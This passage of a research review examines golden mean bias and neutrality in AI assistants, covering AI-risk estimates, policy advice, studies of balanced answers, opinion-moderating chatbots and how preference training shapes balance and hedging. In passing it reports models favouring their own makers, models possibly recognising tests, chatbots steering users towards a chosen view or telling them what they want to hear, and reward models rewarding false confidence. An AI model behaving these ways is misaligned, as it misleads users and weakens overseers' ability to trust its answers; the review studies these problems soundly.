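If models take their figure from published surveys, it may be out of date. The researchers answered in autumn 2023, and several people working on AI safety have since given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated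 slowdown.

Three outspoken people may not be representative of researchers, and their estimates cover different periods and conditions. A new survey with the 2023 wording might find that the typical researcher's estimate of the risk had hardly changed. Estimates hardly changed between 2022 and 2023 either, even though researchers moved the date by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%.

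However, AI has since developed much faster than those researchers expected. They thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Klainerman cites an October 2026 Le Monde article about OpenAI's latest results, with the quotation "They have annihilated my field of research" in its headline. People who were this wrong about the pace of progress have good reason to reconsider their other answers, in either direction.

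Kauk's finding that newer models don't give clearly higher estimates is consistent with a fixed anchor, but also with expert views that have barely changed. If experts have become more worried, a model that still says 10% may sound moderate by the standards of 2023 while understating their current concern.

### Pause, ban, regulate or accelerate?

Two people who both believe in a 10% risk may still disagree about whether to stop building more powerful systems, because they differ over what AI is worth or whether other countries would stop too. Golden mean bias could easily affect models' advice on AI policy. The options run from a ban to acceleration, and moderate regulation, which is in the middle, sounds sensible whatever the evidence.

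No study appears to test whether models favour the middle policy. The closest work measures whether they lean for or against AI in general. Röttger and colleagues use "AI regulation" as the running example in IssueBench, their collection of realistic writing requests, but they don't single it out in their results for models from November 2024. They report that "the societal impact of AI" was among the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini wrote the most consistently neutral text. The others were abortion, genetic engineering, social media, and Democrats and Republicans.

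The wording of the issues may explain part of this. "The societal impact of AI" and "the ethics of abortion" name subjects to discuss, whereas some of the issues the model wrote about most favourably, such as "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", name things people might want to do. "The regulation of AI" is closer to the second group, so neutral text about AI's impact is a poor guide to what a model would write about regulating it.

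In August 2026, *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, on six topics, including AI. Users asked for information, opinions or written texts, and sounded neutral, enthusiastic about AI or sceptical of it. Three other models scored each response from −2 (AI is beneficial and the policy response adequate) to +2 (AI is harmful and the policy response inadequate).

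Both models stayed very close to 0 with neutral users but moved towards the user's side with enthusiasts and sceptics. When Chalkidis used realistic prompts written by a language model, GPT 5.4 mini's informational answers averaged −1.00 for enthusiasts and +0.56 for sceptics, and its opinions averaged −0.26 and +0.68. AI was the only topic on which it accommodated both sides. On the war in Ukraine, for example, it moved readily towards pro-Ukrainian users but much less towards pro-Russian ones.

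A model that always favoured the middle would have stayed near 0 with everyone, so these results look more like accommodation than golden mean bias. The neutral scores are also hard to interpret because, as in IssueBench, a single label covers several kinds of neutral response. The scale also combines two questions, whether AI is beneficial and whether current policy is adequate. The judges might well have scored a response as neutral if it said that AI is very useful and badly under-regulated, since that position agrees with each side on one question.

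The way Chalkidis built the prompts also affected the results. Prompts built from fixed templates had to include a phrase about whether the policy response was adequate, and the model seems to have treated that question as a sign of doubt. With these prompts, its informational answers averaged only −0.28 for enthusiasts but +1.29 for sceptics. An audit that used only templates would have made the same model look considerably more sceptical of AI.

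A simple test for golden mean bias would change which policy is in the middle. One version of a question could offer three options: subsidise faster development, keep the current rules, or license the largest models. Another could offer the current rules, licensing, or a pause. A model that prefers licensing should choose it both times, and one with status quo bias should choose the current rules both times. A model with golden mean bias should switch from the current rules to licensing.

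Grace and colleagues' survey includes two more questions that testers could use, and Kauk's $35 bill suggests that cost would not be an obstacle. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of researchers chose slower, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. But 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority. A model that follows expert opinion should therefore favour more safety research but report a split on speed. A model that chose the middle option on both questions would not reflect this difference.

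Until someone runs such tests, a chatbot's reply to a journalist who asks whether AI should be banned is only anecdotal evidence. Even on Kauk's tightly worded question, models named the same cause of catastrophe in all five runs only 72% of the time. Policy questions leave more room for variation, and hints of what the journalist would like to hear may well influence the reply.

### Whose interests a reassuring answer serves

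If an assistant tells users that the dangers of AI are real but that sensible rules can manage them, the cause could be golden mean bias. It could also be the developer's interests, since a company selling AI might want its customers to hear this. There is some evidence that developers' interests affect what models say.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, respond to them. The 25 prompts included requests for a summary, an opinion of the company's chief executive and advice on whether to cancel a subscription. Judging models scored each response from 1 to 5 on tone, content and completeness.

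Comparing raw scores would be unfair, because some models are more favourable about everything and some companies have milder scandals. Finke and Casper's statistical model adjusts for both. As a simplified example, suppose that on a favourability scale from 0 to 1, a company's models give stories about that company 0.60 and stories about other companies 0.50, while everyone else's models give the same two groups 0.52 and 0.50. The company's partiality is then (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.08.

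| Company | Partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically significant and the last three are not. The largest, for xAI, is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's is less than 0.15. A user would not notice differences this small in a single conversation, though they can be obvious in extreme cases. When given a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, Grok 4.3 advised the user that no change in behaviour towards xAI was needed.

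The experiment doesn't show the cause. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train its models to protect the company, that it might do so by accident, for instance by training on employees' writing, or that a model might develop the tendency without any such influence from its developer. At all four companies with significant results, the newest models were among the least partial. This could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. Anthropic's newest models sometimes told users that Anthropic had made them and advised users to read the answer with this in mind, which is a sensible way to handle a conflict of interest.

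None of this shows that models play down the risks of AI. The stories were about particular companies, and one concerned a customer who waited more than a month for help with a bill. A model could defend its maker over a billing dispute and still be frank about the risk of human extinction from AI. The method also cancels out any tendency that all the models share. If every company's models made AI sound safer than it is, by the same amount in every story, each company's measured partiality would be zero.

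Some other research suggests that models share a tendency to favour AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, although real salaries for such jobs were less than 3% higher than for closely matched ones. Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a survey-based study by Bojic and others, which found that models had more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things humans can). But high estimates of AI salaries do not show that models are complacent about catastrophic risks.

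The models' median estimate of the risk of extinction is 10%, twice the researchers' median, and the most expensive models gave some of the highest figures. These estimates do not seem designed to calm the public. If developers' interests do affect answers about AI risk, the effect is more likely to appear in advice on policy, because regulation would cost companies money.

Testers could separate the two explanations by describing a rule that would burden only the model's own developer, then the same rule burdening only a rival. A model with golden mean bias should give the same advice in both cases, while one that protects its maker should be harsher on the rival. Testers could also change which company the model identifies as its maker. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models' preference for themselves depended on their recognising their own identity. In five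 of six experiments, telling them to be "neutral and unbiased" made no difference.

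## How people rate balanced answers and how these change their views

When Americans rate AI answers to divisive political questions, they like answers that present both sides almost as much as answers that take their own side. The balanced answers did not recommend a middle position or any other, so these ratings give developers little reason to steer users towards the middle. Other experiments have found that talking to an AI can make people's opinions more moderate, mainly when researchers design the chatbot for that purpose. People disagree about whether AI should do this.

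### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that opposing groups approve of as highly and as equally as possible. They tested this definition on 20 American issues that depend largely on values, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly favouring one side, and collected eight answers to each of the 200 questions. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one.

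Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", using a five-point scale that the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. The resulting 208,152 ratings form a public dataset called PARETO.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that an answer gets from the two sides. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The neutral answer, which the researchers call the point of maximum equal approval, is

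y* = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose that supporters and opponents of rent control rate four answers:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

Answer C has the smallest difference, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer B. The neutral answer is therefore B. Without the frontier condition, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

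In the study itself, average approval across the 20 issues was as follows:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
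| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Balance lowered approval by less than 10% compared with answers that took the reader's side. The balanced answers were also the neutral ones, by the formula, on 12 of the 20 issues, far more often than any other kind. But balance lowered approval much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services.

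All the default answers except Grok's got higher approval from liberals than from conservatives. Grok's overall scores from the two groups were nearly equal, but it did better with liberals on some issues, such as abortion and a universal basic income, and better with conservatives on others, such as deportation and taxes on the wealthy. It reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue. All the models' answers got lower approval when the question was politically or emotionally charged.

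These results come from people judging single answers to questions someone else had asked. Someone who has just asked an angry question about abortion may have less patience with a paragraph presenting the other side's view.

### What the balanced answers contained

GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answers by shortening its two one-sided answers. Each balanced answer had a brief opening, two paragraphs of equal length, one for each side, and a closing sentence or so on the trade-offs. The instructions included the words "Do not take a side". For example, a balanced answer on whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 would give the case for and against the increase, but would not recommend a compromise such as $11.

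The study therefore supports presenting both sides but doesn't test recommending the middle. Researchers could test that by adding a ninth answer to each question that recommends a compromise. That answer might not do as well, since a balanced answer gives every reader a paragraph to agree with, while a recommendation of $11 may annoy both people who want $15 and people who want no increase.

Written comments from participants suggest that some readers want an answer that takes a position. A language model sorted the comments by the reasons people gave. Among people who liked a default answer, 20% praised it for taking a reasoned position, compared with 9% of those who liked a balanced one. One participant was glad that Grok had answered a question on gun control without "trying to sugar-coat it".

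Few people complained of false balance. Only 4% of the balanced answers got very low ratings, and about a tenth of the comments on those answers were complaints of false balance, or roughly 0.4% of all balanced answers. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." But the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the balance was fair. As the experiments on news readers suggest, people who underestimate how far experts agree are unlikely to notice when an article or an answer understates that agreement.

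### Why approval is a poor measure of accuracy

Stray and colleagues' formula can favour false balance on factual questions. Partly for this reason, they chose questions about values, asking about carbon taxes, for instance, and not about whether the climate is changing. Suppose that people who accept the evidence on vaccines and autism, and people who reject it, rate two answers. The first answer, that large studies have found no link, scores 0.90 with those who accept the evidence and 0.20 with those who reject it. The second gives each view a paragraph and scores 0.65 with both groups. Both answers are on the frontier, so the formula selects the second, which is misleading.

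The researchers expect approval to push models towards accuracy in practice, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this. This effect depends on readers spotting the misleading claims, and it would not prevent a mistake that both sides share.

Two of their own results give reason for doubt. People rated answers that took their side about as fair as the balanced ones, with an average difference of 2% or less. Among people who liked what they read, 26% of comments on one-sided answers praised their factual accuracy, compared with 13% on balanced ones. The prompt for the one-sided answers had told GPT-5.4 to state its arguments directly as facts. Readers seem to have treated agreement, or a confident tone, as a sign of accuracy.

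### Which answers seem slanted

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied the narrower question of whether an answer seems to favour one political party. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 evaluations.

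Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats perceived it in the models of seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest.

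Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025, Grok now seemed the most left-leaning of the major models. Stray's participants, who rated a later version, split almost evenly over it. xAI may have changed the model. The two studies also measure different things, since both sides can recognise that an answer leans left and still approve of it equally.

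Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then told the models to be neutral. People rated the new answers as better and perceived less slant in them. The drop in perceived slant was larger among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Asked whether to keep the death penalty, one of Google's models gave strong arguments for both positions and pointed out that states remain divided. It did not suggest a compromise, such as keeping executions only for terrorists.

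As in Stray's study, people liked answers that presented both sides and hedged. It is unclear whether the extra arguments or the cautious wording caused this. Researchers could test this by adding words like "complex" and "careful" to a one-sided answer and checking whether people then see less slant.

Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted, and concludes that Americans don't want an AI that echoes their views. This seems to conflict with Stray's finding that people slightly preferred answers on their own side, perhaps because people seldom call an answer slanted when they agree with it. If so, some of the "unslanted" answers that partisans liked may have matched their opinions. This would also explain why Stray's participants found answers on their own side fair.

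Hall does not think neutrality is always right. He gives the example of Gemini, which was asked in February 2024 whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and left it to each person to decide. Hall also worries that neutral answers favour the status quo, and told Harrison that people may see an assistant that just states the facts as biased. He and his colleagues planned to test this with questions whose facts are clear. Their 2025 questions, like Stray's, were mostly about competing values.

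### Conversations that make opinions more moderate

People can approve of an answer without changing their minds. Researchers test whether AI changes opinions by asking people for their views before and after they talk to a chatbot.

*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two experiments with about 5,000 people in which a chatbot asked users to spell out the arguments for their positions, a method called Socratic dialogue. The first experiment concerned gun rules for people with mental illness and compared the dialogue with writing a reflective paragraph, getting AI help in managing emotions, and having AI correct grammar. People with extreme positions moderated them significantly more after the Socratic dialogue than after the other tasks. The comparison groups were essential because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, whatever happens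 in between.

The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared the dialogue with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Views moderated most on abortion, and among people who had little confidence in their views at the start, tended to follow political leaders or seldom dealt with supporters of the other party. Only some of the effects lasted a month.

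Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a trial on the same gun question, with similar comparison groups, to look for ways to improve people's arguments. The transcripts analysed in the working paper suggest that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, not because they argued better.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, built a chatbot much closer to an assistant with golden mean bias. In the first of two trials, 811 Americans rated their views on US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint, 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to persuade participants to choose 4, using different arguments for people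 below the midpoint and people above it. A comparison chatbot tried to make people more confident in their existing views.

Of those who talked to the persuading chatbot, 32.8% moved towards the midpoint, compared with 9.1% in the comparison group. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points, while in the comparison group it rose from 1.80 to 1.84. The effect on distance from the midpoint was still present a month later. But 62% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot did not change their answer, and they trusted it less than the comparison group trusted theirs.

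The trial shows that an assistant can move people to a chosen midpoint, but it doesn't show that moving there was wise. Walter had checked the chatbot's arguments for accuracy, so the chatbot did not need false claims to persuade people. The midpoint was the existing policy, a choice Walter calls debatable. If Congress had doubled aid the week before, "keep the current level" would have meant twice as much money, and the chatbot would still have recommended it as the moderate position.

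Walter's second trial asked whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some participants talked to GPT-4o, others talked to a person who could earn a dollar for changing the participant's mind, and others read a list of the same arguments. Participants' average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.14 points with the AI, 0.10 with the human persuaders and 0.24 with the list. The fall with human persuaders was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the three methods. People enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt that it best addressed their concerns, but the list moved them towards the midpoint at least as much. The trial had no group without persuasion, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

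### What ordinary conversations do

Most assistants aren't instructed to move people to a midpoint. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied something closer to everyday use. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on 65 policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and chatbots themselves. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead of the proposals.

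The researchers compared the changes with those in deliberative polls. In these, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the original questions again. This is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The conversations about travel had no such effect.

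The deliberative polls brought opinions closer together, but the AI conversations did not. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, although the rise was not clearly different from that in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the AI conversations. These results conflict with the Financial Times analysis, which used simulated users and predicted that chatbots would draw people together.

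Average opinion can move in the expected direction while people's opinions move further apart. If three people hold positions 4, 5 and 6 and then move to 4, 6 and 8, the average rises from 5 to 6, and the gap between the lowest and highest doubles from 2 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

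The six models influenced participants' opinions in very similar ways, even though participants rated them differently. GPT-5, for instance, scored lower than the others on most of the qualities people rated, such as how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the replies were. Developers may therefore learn little from user ratings about how an assistant affects people's opinions.

### Is it good if AI makes people more moderate?

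Walter argues that democracies depend on compromise and that polarisation makes compromise difficult. If a cheap chatbot can bring people closer together, everyone benefits. Stray and colleagues similarly favour answers that both sides approve of, because they would rather have one source that both sides trust than a separate source for each. The best support for this view comes from the Socratic experiments, in which the chatbot asked questions without arguing for the middle. People felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups, and some changed how they gave away money as well as what they said.

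Making opinions more moderate does not reliably make people less hostile. In an experiment by Argyle (2025), persuasive messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they treated political opponents. Walter's first trial helped people understand those who disagreed with them, but did not make them like those people more.

Hostility can also fall without anyone changing their position. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that played a supporter of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Compared with talking to an ally who agreed, talking to an opponent who agreed reduced the gap in warmth towards the two parties by about 11% of its original size and the perceived gap between the parties' positions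 by about 19%. Participants' own positions did not become more moderate. Nearly all the effects had gone a month later, but the finding still weakens the argument that people must move to the middle to get along.

Critics can reply that moderation makes opinion more uniform. The similar influence of the six models in *DeliberationBench* supports this concern, as does Hall's finding that most major models seem to lean the same way. But opinions in *DeliberationBench* did not become more alike. A single conversation of about ten minutes can't show what years of use would do, so the long-term danger is plausible but unproven.

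Uniformity is most harmful when a minority is right. In the United States in the 1850s, abolitionists were a minority, and a common middle position was to stop slavery from spreading west but leave it alone in the South. On a scale where 1 is defending slavery, 4 is this compromise and 7 is abolition, a chatbot might move one person from 1 to 4 and another from 7 to 4. The first would be three points closer to the right answer and the second three points further away. Their average error would be unchanged, but neither of them would be left to argue for abolition.

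None of these experiments checked whether the people who moderated their views had been right to begin with. *Beyond argumentation* treats lower support for extreme comments as a success, although some of those comments may have been correct. People with little confidence moderated most, which may be because they had the weakest reasons for their views or just because they were easier to influence.

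Balance may protect minorities, since the formula for maximum equal approval gives a side with 10% of the population as much weight as a side with 90%. But a position must first qualify as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule that chooses a fixed number of sides, k, and guarantees a place to any sufficiently united group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five sides, a group needs 20%. Guaranteeing a place to a view held by 2% would take 50 sides, too many for a readable answer. The rule is based on how many people hold a view, not on how good their arguments are, so a correct idea could go unmentioned until it became popular.

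AI can also help groups find agreement without dropping minority views. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and selects a winner through a simulated election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that participants endorsed its statements more than those written by human mediators. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)* adds that the final versions still represented minority views. Such a statement openly records what a group can accept. An assistant makes a different claim if it presents the same compromise to a single user as the best-supported answer.

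To test whether moderation brings people closer to the truth, researchers could repeat these trials on questions with known answers, including some where the correct answer lies at one end of the scale.

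## Whether preference training rewards hedging

Preference training adjusts an assistant towards the answers that raters choose. If people on both sides of a question accept a balanced answer but dislike one that argues for the other side, balanced answers will win more comparisons than one-sided ones, whatever the evidence supports. This could produce false balance and, under some conditions, golden mean bias. At least one assistant became more balanced during training, but it is unclear how much raters' choices contributed. Raters also often mark down answers that admit uncertainty.

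### When a balanced answer wins

Reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference in value between two answers into the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = s(value of A − value of B), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Under the logistic function s, a rater prefers answer A with probability 0.5 when the two answers are equally good, 0.73 when A is worth 1 more than B, and 0.88 when A is worth 2 more. A rater who sees little difference between two answers therefore picks each about half the time.

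Suppose a user asks whether a city should introduce rent control. One answer argues for it and another sets out both sides. Half the raters support rent control and half oppose it. Supporters value the balanced answer less than the one-sided answer, by an amount a. Opponents value it more, by an amount b. A rater picked at random prefers the balanced answer with probability

(s(−a) + s(b))/2

Because s(−a) = 1 − s(a), this equals 1/2 + (s(b) − s(a))/2, which exceeds one half only if b is greater than a and equals one half if they are equal. With the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, supporters choose the balanced answer 45% of the time and opponents choose it 86% of the time, so it wins 65% of comparisons. With these values, it wins most comparisons as long as fewer than about 88% of the raters support rent control.

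Some evidence suggests that b is larger. In a survey by Stray and colleagues, readers approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers on their own side, and much more than answers on the opposing side. But the readers rated each answer on its own, so their ratings don't give values of a and b for the formula.

The advantage also depends on raters being inconsistent about small differences. If a pool were evenly split, and supporters always chose the one-sided answer, however slightly they preferred it, while opponents always chose the balanced one, the two answers would tie even with b far above a.

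Evidence plays no part in this calculation or in the formula for maximum equal approval. With the same a and b, raters evenly split over whether vaccines cause autism would prefer false balance to an accurate answer 65% of the time. If 95% of them accepted the science, they would usually prefer the accurate answer. By this reasoning, preference training is most likely to produce false balance on questions where experts agree but raters are divided.

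An answer that recommends a compromise is a different case, because it doesn't include a paragraph arguing each side. Suppose supporters want a minimum wage of $15, opponents want $7, and an answer recommending $11 competes with one recommending $15. If raters' dislike grows in proportion to the distance from what they want, supporters lose as much from the compromise as opponents gain, and the answers tie. If dislike grows with the square of the distance, it is 0 for a rater's own position, 1 for the compromise and 4 for the opposite position. Supporters then lose 1 from the compromise (a = 1), opponents gain 3 (b = 3), and the compromise wins 61% of comparisons. Preference training could therefore teach golden mean bias if people strongly dislike distant positions and barely mind nearby ones.

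### From raters' choices to a trained model

With more than two answers, fitting a reward model resembles holding an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their Borda score, a measure from an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any reward to any answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for raters who differ in ways that aren't included in the reward model's inputs.

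Suppose 100 raters rank three answers about rent control: one for, one against and one balanced. Sixty rank them for, balanced, against. The other forty rank them balanced, against, for. "For" beats "balanced" by 60 to 40, but everyone prefers "balanced" to "against". The balanced answer's Borda score, which is its average win rate against the other two, is therefore (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, while the score of "for" is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. The balanced answer gets the higher reward although most raters prefer "for". Halpern and colleagues note that critics have long complained that the Borda rule favours bland options over distinctive ones.

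The result in the same example is fragile. If the model had written the argument for rent control in four slightly different wordings, each version would score 0.54 and the balanced answer only 0.52, even though no rater had changed their mind. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the winner can depend on which drafts happen to be compared.

Training can also turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually limit how far the assistant may move from its starting point. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe,

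new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

where a larger β means a looser limit. A 65% win rate corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.64. If the model begins by writing balanced answers a quarter of the time, this raises the share to 39% when β is 1 and to 89% when β is 5. Raters with a fairly mild preference could therefore end up with an assistant that is nearly always balanced.

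### A model before and after training

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for this kind of change in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Tam compared the base version, which has had only pretraining, with the version Meta trained as an assistant by giving both 84 sentence openings. Many were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others were not, such as "The best way to cook a steak is".

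Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the trained model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then gave each opening a partisan score based on the activity it produced. The scores varied less in the trained version, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.235 in the base version.

The text changed as well. The base version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The trained version described what Medicare for All is and listed arguments on both sides of abortion. Tam reports that the trained version wrote balanced text for every political opening. Both versions gave similar advice about steak, though the trained one first called it "a matter of personal preference".

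In the examples Tam prints, the trained model describes policies or lists arguments without recommending a compromise. The result therefore supports the idea that training produces balanced text, but it is not evidence of golden mean bias.

The partisan score needs some caution too. Tam built it from the trained version, so it may not measure the base version's partisanship properly. It also evidently reflects style as well as politics. The trained version's average was slightly on the Republican side, although its text did not lean right. Tam attributes most of this offset to the sample of tweets, and part of the rest to the model's formal style with numbered lists, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

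More importantly, Meta combined preference training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so comparing the model before and after both can't show which one made it balanced. Tam also studied only one small model, and other developers use different raters and methods.

### When raters accept several answers

If raters would accept either a one-sided or a balanced answer, making them choose one hides the fact that they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this loss of information with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on local topics such as language, religion and work. Three language models each answered every prompt, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the three answers, including none.

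On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others. The answer in position A was the most accepted on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. But a majority accepted the answers in those positions on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively, so C was nearly as widely accepted as A and B.

Some of the discarded answers were balancing ones. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. On a prompt about using the Malay language in a private company, a practical answer also beat one that explained the tension between national identity and business communication. Unlike in the rent control illustration, the balancing answer lost in these examples even though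 most participants found it acceptable.

The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-accepted answers shows little more than how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted every answer with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers by chance. Participants were probably not marking answers at random, since they gave reasons for their choices and Chua and colleagues found no sign that those who accepted more answers had worse judgement.

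The count of winners is also shaky, because 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place. The way the researchers broke those ties could explain part of A's lead. They also didn't train a reward model, and real preference training usually learns from many comparisons instead of keeping one winner per prompt. The study is better evidence about the questions put to raters. Someone who finds two answers acceptable but has to pick one may choose based on a minor point of style, and the reward model will learn from that choice.

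### Raters and reward models dislike uncertainty

Hedged answers do worse than balanced ones in preference training. In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined datasets used for this training and found that human raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. More recent reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark, with questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

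A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training an assistant with these models would reward it for sounding sure even when it was guessing.

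Assistants often sound sure when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They also hedged 11.1% of their correct ones, so a hedge was a weak sign that an answer was wrong.

People have reason to mark down hedged answers, since hedging makes an answer harder to use. In one part of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI system sometimes hedged when it was right, and people accepted 49% of those correct answers, compared with 87% without the hedge. The differences in that part of the experiment were not statistically significant. In another part, the researchers hedged only the wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers then fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. Hedges helped people when they marked wrong answers, and a reward model that penalises every hedge will not teach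 a language model to use them that way.

Fein and colleagues largely corrected the problem by finding and removing the pattern of activity associated with hedging in each reward model. The corrected models tended to favour plain answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Developers can therefore train an assistant to express doubt appropriately.

These findings are evidence against the idea that preference training rewards hedging in general. They are less informative about balanced answers to political questions, because Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers. "I'm not sure whether rent control works" expresses doubt, while "there are strong arguments on both sides" can sound entirely confident. Raters might dislike the first and like the second. If so, preference training could make assistants both less candid about uncertainty and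 more balanced, which would be unfortunate on questions where the evidence favours one side.

### The pull towards the user

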